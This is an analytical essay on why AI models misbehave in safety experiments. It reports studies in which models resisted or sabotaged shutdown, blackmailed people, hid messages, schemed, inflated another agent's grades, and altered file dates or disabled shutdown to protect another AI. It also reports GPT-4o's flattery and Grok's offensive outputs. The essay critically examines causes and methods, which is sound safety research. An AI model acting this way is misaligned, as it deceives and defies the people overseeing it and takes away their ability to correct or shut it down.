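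The best measurements are of whether a model refuses a harmful request, which is a simpler behavior. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random draws. Another AI model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

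At a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the most probable fragment, the label still changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the computation and to inconsistent labelling. At a temperature of 1, the label changed for 13% to 24% of requests, but full compliance was at its lowest, 3.0%. Larsen warns that this may not mean the models were safer, because some answers at high temperatures may have been too incoherent to be useful.

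In this experiment, temperature affected the consistency of individual decisions more clearly than it affected overall safety. About 89% of the requests involving copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of those about self-harm were. An average over hundreds of requests can hide such differences. A scenario experiment usually runs one situation many times, so it resembles one of Larsen's requests more than the average. If that situation is a borderline case for the model, temperature could matter a great deal.

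Repeating the runs doesn't remove this dependence. A hundred runs at one temperature give a good estimate of the rate at that temperature, but not at another. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer agreed with the majority of repeated answers 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at 1. Researchers therefore need more runs at higher temperatures to learn what a model usually does.

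Outside researchers can no longer vary the temperature of many recent models. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related settings. GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message that a developer posted in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*. The setting is then the same every time outsiders run the model, so its effect becomes part of what they call the model version.

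According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can adjust how much the model thinks through an "effort" setting, which defaults to medium. On Claude Opus 5 the default was high. A researcher who runs the same test on both models without setting the effort will change both the model version and the effort, and may attribute a difference to the new version when it comes partly from the lower effort.

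### When a company asks what changed

Companies have named some of these settings as the cause when a deployed product suddenly misbehaved. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt had directed it to give a particular response on a political topic.

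In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. Its engineers ran ablations to find the lines responsible, which included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering, OpenAI pointed to a change in training. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said weakened the main reward that had kept the flattery in check. It also said that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. This resembles Mackie's idea of conditions that are sufficient only in combination.

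In these cases the causal field is the product's own history. The question is why Grok misbehaved on one day and not the day before, so only something that changed can be the answer. Researchers would treat the system prompt as background in a scenario experiment, but it becomes the obvious cause when someone has just edited it. The edit was also abnormal, at least in the May case, because it was unauthorized.

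Comparing a product's behavior over time is less controlled than running an experiment, because users' posts and the news also change from day to day. xAI's ablations in July strengthened its explanation because they let the engineers test individual lines instead of relying on the timing. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, which removed the whole update at once and so could not show which part was responsible.

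These explanations leave out whatever stayed the same. xAI said the July update was independent of the underlying language model. That is correct about what changed, but it doesn't show that the model played no part. Another company's model might not have praised Hitler when given the same instructions. To find out, someone would have to keep the instructions fixed and vary the model, as Anthropic did with 16 models.

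The GPT-4o case includes a similar omission. Before restoring the earlier version, OpenAI edited the system prompt, and it said the edit reduced much of the harm. So the lack of such an instruction was also a condition of the flattery. But the earlier version had behaved acceptably without the instruction, so the lack of one could not explain why the flattery began in April.

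## What happens to the attribution when background settings are varied too?

When researchers vary the background too, goals and goal conflicts are still among the strongest influences on misbehavior, but instructions about how a model should behave are about as strong. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, April 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides the most thorough evidence. The researchers varied 12 parts of the situation at once and tested 23 models.

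### The critique behind the study

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), also from the Institute, had criticized research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. It compared this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to sign in sentences until the psychologist Herb Terrace studied the recordings and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realizing it.

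In their view, scheming research relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked hypotheses and control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models as if they had beliefs and desires. They objected to Anthropic's blackmail scenario because it closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The scenario could not show how often a model would do the same in a less contrived situation.

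That study had a control arm, so the complaint about missing controls doesn't apply to it, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that not every criticism applies to every paper. But the control arm kept the rest of the contrived scenario, so it doesn't address their objection to the scenario itself.

They also proposed keeping the structure of a conflict and changing the story around it. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend dessert A, and the model then reads that dessert B is better. If it wavers between the two desserts, its behavior has the same form as wavering between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down, but nobody would find it alarming.

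### Twelve factors at once

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 test environments, three adapted from Anthropic's scenarios. Each gives the model a chance at "unsanctioned behavior", which is usually milder than blackmail. For example, an AI that selects important messages for a chief executive can hide one that recommends discontinuing the AI, and an AI spam filter can mark a security alert about an AI as spam.

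The researchers call the scenario elements they varied "factors". Strategic factors affect whether misbehavior would make sense for an agent pursuing a goal.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| **Goal instruction:** does the system prompt assign a goal? | **Conduct:** does the prompt forbid misaligned actions, encourage creativity or do neither? |
| **Goal conflict:** do the AI's values clash with people's? | **Independence:** should the AI act alone or consult people? |
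| **Threat:** does the AI face replacement, a milder threat or none? | **Reasoning:** how should the AI think about its task? |
| **Oversight:** will a person review its actions? | **Filler:** how much irrelevant material is there? |
| **Efficacy:** would misbehavior achieve its purpose? | **Date:** when does the scenario take place? |
| **Privacy:** can people read its reasoning? | **Reasoning tag:** what label marks off its reasoning? |

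With a few exceptions, every factor varied in every environment. For each run, the researchers drew each factor's value at random, independently of the others. Runs with and without a threat therefore had about the same mix of goals, instructions and dates, so any difference in misbehavior between them had to come from the threat or from chance. The models misbehaved in about 21% of the 628,653 runs.

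Researchers more often change one element at a time from a fixed starting point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, started from a "high-pressure baseline" with high stakes and an explicit goal, where agents misbehaved in 70.3% of runs. Making the goal implicit lowered that rate to 44.2%. From the same baseline, the rate fell to 57.6% when the prompt made the agent liable for the outcome and rose to 76.9% when it made the user liable. These figures don't show whether liability would matter as much with an implicit goal. Varying all the factors together gives each one's average effect across many combinations of the others.

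### Measuring an effect with odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. At a probability of 20%, the odds are 0.25. An odds ratio is the number by which a change multiplies the odds. An odds ratio of 2 would raise those odds to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. The same ratio would raise a probability of 1% to about 2%, and a probability of 96% to about 98%.

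Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much greater relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4, adding a goal conflict to the threat raised the blackmail rate by 10 points, from 86% to 96%, and multiplied the odds by about 4. Leaving out the prohibition raised the rate from 37% to 96% and multiplied the odds by about 41.

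To estimate the effects of all 12 factors together, the researchers used logistic regression, which here amounts to this formula:

odds of misbehavior = *B* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*₁₂

*B* is the baseline for one model in one environment. Each *m* is a multiplier that depends on the value of one factor in that run, and the software fits the multipliers to the data.

The formula assumes that a factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. Gemma 3 12B's results are consistent with this, even though the threat and the goal conflict seemed to have an effect only together. Suppose the baseline odds are 0.00025 and each factor multiplies them by 40. The rate would then be about 1% with either factor alone and 29% with both, close to the measured rates of at most 1% and 28%. Two causes can therefore seem to need each other when their effects are measured in percentage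 points, even if each has a constant effect on the odds.

Some factors may still combine in ways the formula misses. The researchers checked whether efficacy mattered more when combined with certain other factors, found nothing significant, and did not look further.

### Which factors mattered most?

The largest effects came from the goal instruction, the goal conflict, and the instructions about conduct and independence. The two goal factors also had the most consistent effects. In separate analyses of each pair of model and environment, 92% of their clear effects were increases in misbehavior. Threats had less consistent effects, and oversight even less so.

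Threats and goal conflicts both increased misbehavior here, as they did in Anthropic's results. But the threat was not among the strongest factors, although it had been nearly sufficient to make Claude Opus 4 misbehave in the blackmail scenario. Both results can be true because most of the Institute's runs involved other models and milder acts.

Anthropic's main comparison removed the assigned goal and the conflict together, while the Institute varied them separately and found that each had an effect. Part of the effect attributed to the conflict in 2025 may therefore have come from the sentence that gave the model its goal.

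More capable models, especially the Claude 4.5 models, seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this came from one environment, in which a user asks the AI to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned because time was short. Excluding this environment and three others in which the misbehavior was debatable made the effects of both goal factors much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

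Whether misbehavior would achieve anything had only a small effect on how often models misbehaved. This is some evidence that they were reacting to prominent parts of the story rather than calculating consequences. But the goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs, while the clue that misbehavior would fail could be a single calendar entry, which the models may have missed.

Some background settings mattered as little as most people would assume. The reasoning tag had almost no effect. Some researchers suspected that a tag common in safety tests changes how models act, and the results weakly support this for the most capable models. Small changes in the wording of a user's request also made almost no difference.

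### Can a percentage measure a cause?

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked how much of each model's behavior the strategic factors explained. They fitted four regressions to its runs, using only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic ones, all 12, or none. They scored each regression by its log-likelihood, which is higher the more probability the regression gave to what the model actually did. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the improvements over the regression with no factors when it includes the strategic factors, the non-strategic factors and all 12. The strategic share is

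(*A* − *B* + *C*) / 2*C*

Suppose *A* is 60, *B* is 50 and *C* is 100. The strategic factors improve the score by 60 on their own, but by only 50 when the non-strategic factors are already in the regression. The formula averages the two improvements, which gives 55, and divides by the total of 100, so the strategic share is 55%.

In the actual data, strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the improvement, and the share for most models was between 30% and 70%. This comparison excludes six models because the evidence about them was too limited. There was no clear trend toward more or less strategic behavior as models became more capable. The share differed greatly between environments, even between some with similar themes and structures.

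"Slightly over half" is a share of what the 12 factors explain, not of the misbehavior as a whole. For a few pairs of model and environment, the researchers ran a fuller regression that also included details specific to each environment. On average, the fuller regression captured about half of what could have been predicted from the known conditions, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less.

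In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), a reprint of a 1974 article, the geneticist Richard Lewontin explains why such percentages are a poor measure of causes. Some people took a large genetic share of the variation in a human trait to mean that changing the environment would do little. Lewontin replied that a simple change in the environment can completely alter a trait even if all of its earlier variation was genetic.

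It makes no sense to ask what percentage of one blackmail email came from the threat and what percentage from the email tool. That would be like comparing the contributions of a man who mixes mortar and a man who lays bricks by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick in their wall. If both men laid bricks, we could count how many each laid. For the emails, we can answer a different question, how much of the variation across many runs is due to each factor, but the answer depends on what varied.

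A gene that is the same in everyone accounts for none of the variation in a trait, even if the trait depends on it completely. Anthropic's email tool was likewise constant, so it accounts for none of the variation in blackmail, even if the blackmail depended on it. The Institute's study used a temperature of 1 for every model, so temperature's share of the variation is zero, whatever effect it might have. Giving constants no share of the variation is the statistical counterpart of Mackie's rule about the causal field.

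The share also depends on how often each value of a factor appears. If a factor with a modest effect is present in a proportion *p* of runs, its contribution is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). The system prompt assigned a goal in 89% of the Institute's runs, which gives 0.098. An even split would give 0.25, so the same instruction, with the same effect, would have contributed about two and a half times as much, and the models' behavior would have looked more strategic. Explicit bans on unwanted or misaligned actions appeared in 15% of runs. An even split would have roughly doubled their contribution and made the behavior look less strategic.

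Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of proportions is neutral. Even equal proportions depend on which options the researchers thought of including. *Diversity and its causes* raises the same problem for genetics and asks whether the analysis should give every combination equal weight, follow the researcher's interests or match the real population. Matching the real population of AI agents would require knowing how often companies give them such goals, threats and instructions.

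Lewontin also warned that averages can hide opposite effects. If one genotype does better in the heat and another does worse, averaging the two can make temperature seem not to matter. Filler text showed a similar pattern in the Institute's study. More filler was associated with more misbehavior in Anthropic's models and less in Meta's, while it made almost no difference to Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. An average over developers would make filler look less important than it is for some developers' models.

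The strategic share also leaves out differences between models, because the researchers calculated it separately for each one. These differences can be large. Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the message recommending its own discontinuation in 25% of runs, while GPT-5 never did in 347 runs. *From 8B to Frontier*, a sequel to *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, reports a larger gap among newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three others misbehaved in at most 1% of runs under all five sets of instructions tested, including one that said no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs and leaked information in 98%.

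### When researchers tune a scenario before they test it

In the first versions of the Institute's environments, the models typically never misbehaved, so the researchers revised the environments until some did, much as Anthropic had tuned its prompts. This is acceptable if the aim is only to show that a behavior can occur, but it can distort a later ablation, a problem Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis.

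In their example, researchers write a scenario with a threat, see no misbehavior, and keep revising until they find a version that produces it. They then remove the threat, and the rate falls. The rate would probably fall even if threats made no general difference, because the researchers chose that exact text for its unusually high rate, and most changes to it would bring the rate closer to average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model has a general tendency to protect itself.

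Suppose one scenario text in ten has a misbehavior rate of 60% and the rest have a rate of 5%, whether or not they contain a threat. Researchers try texts with a threat until they find one at 60%. Deleting the threat produces a new text, which has a one in ten chance of being at 60%. Its expected rate is 10.5%, so the ablation would usually show a large drop. Removing one element changes a real scenario less than this, so the effect should be smaller, but it arises in the same way.

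In this example, the threat is still a cause relative to the scenario the researchers chose, because removing it from that text lowers the rate. The mistake is to extend the result to a wider field of scenarios. If the researchers picked the scenario because a few runs happened to show a high rate, even the narrower claim could be wrong, since the rate might have fallen on a rerun of the unchanged text.

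As a precaution, the Institute's researchers tested each revised environment on random combinations of factors instead of only on the combination most likely to cause trouble, and they chose the models for these tests at random. A revision therefore had to increase misbehavior in general, not just when there was a threat. The researchers also registered their questions and methods in advance.

The protection was incomplete because conditions that the researchers expected to cause misbehavior appeared more often in the random combinations. For example, three quarters of runs had a goal conflict, so the tuning still favored it somewhat. The environments also remained artificial despite the precautions. The researchers had revised them to produce misbehavior, and some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, often wrote that they might be in a test.

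Wang and colleagues also rewrote their scenarios, but they stopped when an AI judge rated the dilemma sharp enough, rather than when agents misbehaved. Some of their later changes raised the rate of misbehavior, from 70.3% to 88.2% when the stakes were low and to 98.7% when the prompt told the agent to reason as a utilitarian. Regression to the mean would mostly produce decreases, so it is unlikely to explain their results as a whole.

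### Goals in 400 generated scenarios

Ruan, Nair and colleagues released a much larger set of scenarios in *SchemeArena* (September 2026). AI models wrote the scenarios, each of which has a harmless short-term task, a set of tools and a long-term goal such as staying in operation. Four models then attempted the tasks, with instructions that included the long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it. The researchers kept a scenario only if an AI judge found that at least one of the four had schemed, which left 400 scenarios.

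In versions with no long-term goal, hint, pressure or oversight, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81%, and adding pressure to the goal made little difference.

The researchers conclude that explicit goals are the strongest driver of scheming. This fits the Institute's finding that goals matter more than threats, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The researchers kept a scenario if at least one of four models schemed in it with the goal in place, so some of the drop in scheming without the goal could be regression to the mean. That part is probably small, because the selection rule was lenient and models with a goal schemed about three times in four.

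A bigger problem is that the AI models writing the scenarios had instructions to make the long-term goal conflict with the short-term task. Adding the goal instruction therefore also added a goal conflict, and unlike the Institute's experiment, this one can't separate the two.

The assigned goal can also meet part of the judge's criteria for scheming. A run counts as scheming if the agent pursues a misaligned objective beyond its task and does so covertly. An agent whose instructions include such an objective can meet the first condition by following them. Summerfield and colleagues had warned about this ambiguity between scheming and obedience, though obedience alone isn't enough because the agent must also act covertly.

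The scheming that remained without any of these elements is harder to explain. Ruan and colleagues suggest that agents can work out a misaligned strategy from their role, task and tools. But the scenario writers were also told to give each agent's character a long-term incentive for power. If that description stayed in the prompt, removing the goal left part of the motive in place.

Some of the remaining cases may also be false alarms. In a comparison with human annotators, the judge's accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and it missed none of the runs the annotators called scheming. Together, these figures imply that the judge labelled every run in the sample as scheming, including all those the annotators considered harmless.

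### Does the prospect of an audit deter a model?

Anthropic's original blackmail prompts gave no probability that anyone would audit the AI. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) added one to the system prompt, set at 0%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%, and tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Harmful behavior declined as the probability rose, by 18 to 49 percentage points. The probability also came up more in the models' reasoning.

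Other prompts included warnings that misbehavior would lead to layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other AI agents. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but the warnings had no consistent effect on their rates of harmful behavior.

The effect of oversight seems to depend heavily on how a prompt describes it. Oversight had little consistent effect in the Institute's study, where a user might just mention that she would check the emails afterward. In *SchemeArena*, three models schemed about five percentage points more often when the prompt said that people were monitoring their actions but not their thoughts. With about 400 runs in each condition, chance could explain any one of those increases. A stated audit probability is more explicit than either of these descriptions, which may be why it had a larger effect.

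In another condition, the models were told that the scenario was a behavioral evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4's harmful behavior fell to its level under a high audit probability, and DeepSeek-R1's fell partway, but Claude Opus 4's hardly changed. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed far more often when it called the situation real than when it called it a test. Since being told it was a test made so little difference, its belief that the situation was real may not have been the main reason for that gap, although a model can read such a statement without believing it.

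## Was shutdown resistance caused by self-preservation or by the instructions?

Unclear instructions explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown in 2025 experiments better than a wish to survive does. This explanation works less well for some other models, which kept resisting after researchers made the instructions much clearer. Two teams studied nearly the same behavior and named different causes, partly because they compared different sets of cases.

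### Palisade's math problems

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of simple math problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or interfere, for instance by rewriting the shutdown script.

OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown, and three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs even though Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown whether or not the task was complete. Claude Opus 4 never resisted in these early tests, with or without the instruction. Yet it usually resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement in Anthropic's scenario, so a general drive to survive would explain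 its behavior poorly.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish later published a much larger version of the study, which covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, according to *Shutdown Resistance*, an online summary of research on the subject. Grok 4 resisted shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

The published title, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance*, names unfinished work as the cause. News outlets disagreed about what the study found. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that chatbots may be developing a "survival drive", while ScienceAlert reported that Palisade thought a drive to complete the assigned task was more likely.

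Palisade tested for a survival motive by varying the prompt. In one version, it warned the model that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again after a shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in every model Palisade tested this way. Palisade was cautious about this result because the warning was so unrealistic that the models had probably recognized the situation as fiction. In another version, Palisade told the model to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to shut down. That lowered resistance in o3 but not in the other models.

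The instruction's position also mattered. Some critics suggested that models ignored the instruction to allow shutdown because it was in the user's message, so Palisade moved it to the system prompt. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the system prompt over user messages, so the move should have reduced resistance, but the models sabotaged the shutdown script more often, and Palisade had no explanation for this. Palisade also found that o4-mini resisted more than twice as often at high reasoning effort as at medium, while most other models hardly changed.

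### Google DeepMind's follow-up

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rebuilt the experiment and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reported the results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

In their version, the model has to fetch math problems by running a command called next_task until it receives the message "Done", and then submit all its answers. The third time it runs the command, it gets a problem and a notice that running the command again will shut the computer down. If it runs the command again as instructed, it can never submit its answers.

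The researchers changed the instructions and then the timing of the shutdown, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning of a possible shutdown, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, plus news that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
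| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In every run where Gemini had a warning and still failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. It also often wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle. An AI judge found this idea in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and 89% of those with one. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably assume the announcement is part of the game.

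The researchers concluded that the resistance resulted from ambiguous instructions in a situation with conflicting goals. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but argued that this set-up is too sensitive to wording to measure one. They also considered the behavior a real concern, because a developer can't foresee every situation in which an agent will have to interpret its instructions. They called this a risk of accidents, as distinct from a model pursuing its own agenda.

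The models' doubts about the puzzle are weaker evidence than the changes in compliance, because the researchers didn't control the doubts. If easy problems made the task look like a trick, harder ones should have reduced resistance, but resistance barely changed when Palisade used them.

### Immediate compliance and successful sabotage

Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model ran next_task on its next turn. Listing the files first counted as non-compliance, and so did submitting the answers early, even if the model then let the computer shut down. The 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage.

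Palisade and Google DeepMind judged resistance by different standards, which probably explains much of the apparent conflict between their results. Palisade reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every early test that included the instruction to allow shutdown, while Google DeepMind measured 84% compliance with a similar instruction. In the other 16% of runs, some of Gemini's actions were harmless by Palisade's standard, such as reading the shutdown script. Others were attempts at sabotage, such as renaming the script or removing the permission to run it.

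The stricter measure makes the 100% figures more impressive because they rule out even delay. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate of non-compliance is probably below 0.4%. But the instruction that produced the first of these figures not only gave shutdown priority but also told the model to keep running next_task. The researchers added that line because Gemini sometimes ran no command at all, apparently believing that this was how to accept the shutdown, and their measure counted those runs as failures. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling the model how to comply, rather than from clarifying which instruction took priority.

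*Why Did My Model Do That?*, a later post on diagnosing models' motives, describes this as a general difficulty. It recommends changing the prompt as the most effective way to check a suspected motive, but warns that researchers may not know what else the change altered.

The teams also reported different results for clearer instructions. Palisade's clarified prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind ran Palisade's prompts in its own environment and agreed that they worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. With that wording, neither o3 nor o4-mini tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each version. But a Palisade researcher later wrote that the same instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tried.

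That disagreement is factual, and the teams could settle it by running the same prompts on the same models in the same environment. Until then, the finding that clear instructions stop the resistance is secure for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google DeepMind's set-up and fairly secure for o3 and o4-mini. It doesn't extend to Grok 4, which Google DeepMind did not test.

### Two fields, and two necessary conditions

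Palisade mostly takes the instructions as given. Its causal field consists of models that have a task to finish and an order to allow shutdown, and Palisade asks why some of them sabotage the shutdown script. The model varies within that field while the order stays fixed, and Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 clearly behaved differently.

For Google DeepMind, the causal field is mainly one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, under several sets of instructions. The wording of those instructions separates the runs in which the model complied from those in which it did not. Palisade also varied the wording, but it treated the resistance that remained under a clear instruction as the important result, rather than the drop in resistance that Google DeepMind emphasized.

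The last row of Google DeepMind's results supports Palisade's title. Gemini never resisted when it had the original instructions but no unfinished task. So in the version without a warning, resistance required both an incomplete task and instructions that did not make clear that shutdown came first. Gemini did not comply immediately in about 930 of that version's 1,000 runs. Judging by the rates alone, removing either condition would have prevented practically all 930, if the rewritten instruction worked by making clear that shutdown came first. "Incomplete tasks" and "ambiguous instructions" are therefore two INUS conditions of the same behavior, and the two studies' headlines don't contradict each other.

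The evidence against self-preservation is less complete. Google DeepMind told Gemini that a newer model would replace it, but only in the version with clear priorities, where compliance was already 100%, so any effect of the threat would be hard to detect. If the true rate of resistance under clear instructions were one in 100,000 and the threat multiplied the odds by ten, a thousand runs would still have about a 90% chance of showing no resistance.

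When Palisade added its warning about never running again to less effective instructions, resistance rose. The two results are compatible if a threat to the model's existence makes a difference only when the instructions alone don't prevent resistance. Google DeepMind's result counts against a survival drive strong enough to override a clear order. Palisade's result suggests that, in some models, the prospect of permanent shutdown adds to whatever else makes them resist. It does not show why, since a model playing a character in a story about a threatened AI would react the same way.

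*Why Did My Model Do That?* reports further evidence against a survival motive. The researchers studied models that deliberately did badly on math problems, and DeepSeek R1's responses to changes in the prompt suggested that it was not trying to preserve itself. The same tests gave similar results for o3, but the researchers were less confident about them because o3's developer does not publish the model's full reasoning.

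A Palisade researcher who had discussed the matter with Nanda said they both thought a drive to complete the task explained much of the behavior, and that Palisade had never attributed it to a general survival motive. The coverage, more than the two teams, presented the dispute as a sharp choice between survival and instructions.

### The argument in the comments

The post by Google DeepMind led to a deeper disagreement between a commenter on LessWrong and one of the study's authors. The commenter accepted the data but thought the authors had explained away the interesting part. In the commenter's view, shutdown resistance is worth studying because of an old prediction called instrumental convergence. An AI with almost any goal can pursue that goal better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on survival. A model that resists shutdown to finish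 its math problems is doing what the prediction describes.

The commenter also thought the clear instruction showed only that Gemini prioritized a direct order over its task. The model may still have recognized that avoiding shutdown would help it complete the task. Developers can forbid one such strategy in a prompt, but they can't list them all. For example, a model ordered to accept shutdown might still report its user to the government if that served its goal.

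The author replied by distinguishing two kinds of resistance. In the narrow kind, a model acts to prevent a shutdown because it would interrupt the model's task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The narrow kind can explain all of Google DeepMind's results, so the author no longer counted this experiment as evidence for the general kind, but allowed that a subtle effect might exist.

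The author thinks it matters whether a goal comes from the model's context or is intrinsic to the model. If the goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also limit it, for instance by giving shutdown priority over everything else. An intrinsic goal would persist across contexts and might not yield to such an instruction. The commenter found little comfort in this difference, because a model that concludes anew in every session that it should avoid shutdown would behave much like one with a permanent goal of survival.

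The author and the commenter disagree partly because they use different causal fields. The author compares runs in which Gemini has an unfinished task with runs in which it doesn't, or in which the order of priority is clear. The model's general ability to reason from goals to means is constant across these runs. The commenter wants to know why an AI system would resist shutdown at all, when a pocket calculator would not. That question needs a wider field, which includes systems that do not reason about how to reach a goal, and in that field the model's goal-directed reasoning is an obvious part of the answer. Both can be right, because Google DeepMind's experiment did not vary what the commenter considers the cause.

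Other parts of the disagreement are factual. Choosing a causal field won't settle whether models have goals that persist when the prompt changes. To help answer this, one commenter proposed giving a model its goal through further training instead of through the prompt, then checking whether it resists shutdown without any conflicting instructions. One of the study's authors expected stronger resistance in that case.

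The two sides also disagree about how well instructions will work. The author thought the worst risks would become much easier to manage if developers could state priorities in ordinary language and have models follow them, and expected better models to understand such instructions better. The commenter expected goal-directed reasoning to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. The author conceded that a general line such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user" would not have stopped Gemini, because the model can't tell what the user intends in such a strange situation. This weakens the case for instructions as a safeguard, since developers would need to anticipate a conflict to write the instruction that resolves it.

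Neither view establishes how common the behavior is outside these tests. The Palisade researcher acknowledged that people can find a prompt for almost any behavior if they search long enough, so it matters how hard the experimenters looked. Palisade found the resistance in about the second set-up it tried, which makes heavy tuning an unlikely explanation. But its order to finish the problems conflicted with its order to accept the shutdown. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* lists conflicting directives among the flaws that can make a behavior look more interesting than it is.

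### When the model protects another AI

Experiments from 2026 at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz are harder to explain by a drive to complete the task. A team led by Dawn Song asked a model to evaluate another AI agent or manage the files on its server. If the model did the job faithfully, the other agent would shut down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all seven models tested sometimes protected the other agent, a behavior the researchers call peer preservation.

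The models tried to protect the other agent in several ways. In one task, the model had to grade a set of answers that the researchers had designed to fail, and some models inflated the score. In another, the model was told to move only files updated in 2025 or later from a server that was about to close. The file containing the other agent's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) was dated 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro changed the date so that the file would qualify. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

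In Palisade's experiment, a model had to resist shutdown to finish its assignment, whereas here it had to depart from its assignment to protect the other agent. An unfinished task therefore can't explain the behavior in the same way, and the instructions did not conflict with each other.

Song told Kahn that the prompts never mentioned peer preservation and did not stress the importance of completing the task. This addresses a concern from another Google DeepMind study, from March 2026, in which researchers traced earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts that emphasized the model's goal. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing. Such prompts can't fully explain the earlier findings, since Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even without an assigned goal. But the study made it reasonable to ask whether the wording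 of the prompt explained the results of any later experiment.

Song's answer rules out only that possible cause, so other parts of the scenario may have caused the behavior. The models learned about their relationship with the other agent from a company file or a memory summary, which included a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication that describes the original design, notes that the system prompt also described the relationship in one setting. Models protected even bad peers to some extent, but they protected good ones more, so the history is one of the causes in a causal field that includes all three kinds of peer.

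*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a blog post in which the original researchers suggested several explanations, including "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" and "something resembling AI solidarity". Their main experiments could not separate these two because the subject was always an AI.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* widened the causal field by replacing the other agent with a human employee while keeping the history the same. The employee would lose the job after a low score. The four models did not protect AIs significantly more or less than humans. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result favors a general reluctance to harm others over loyalty to AI as the explanation. It also makes the label "peer preservation" look too narrow, much as calling the behavior in Palisade's experiment "self-preservation"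 assumed too much.

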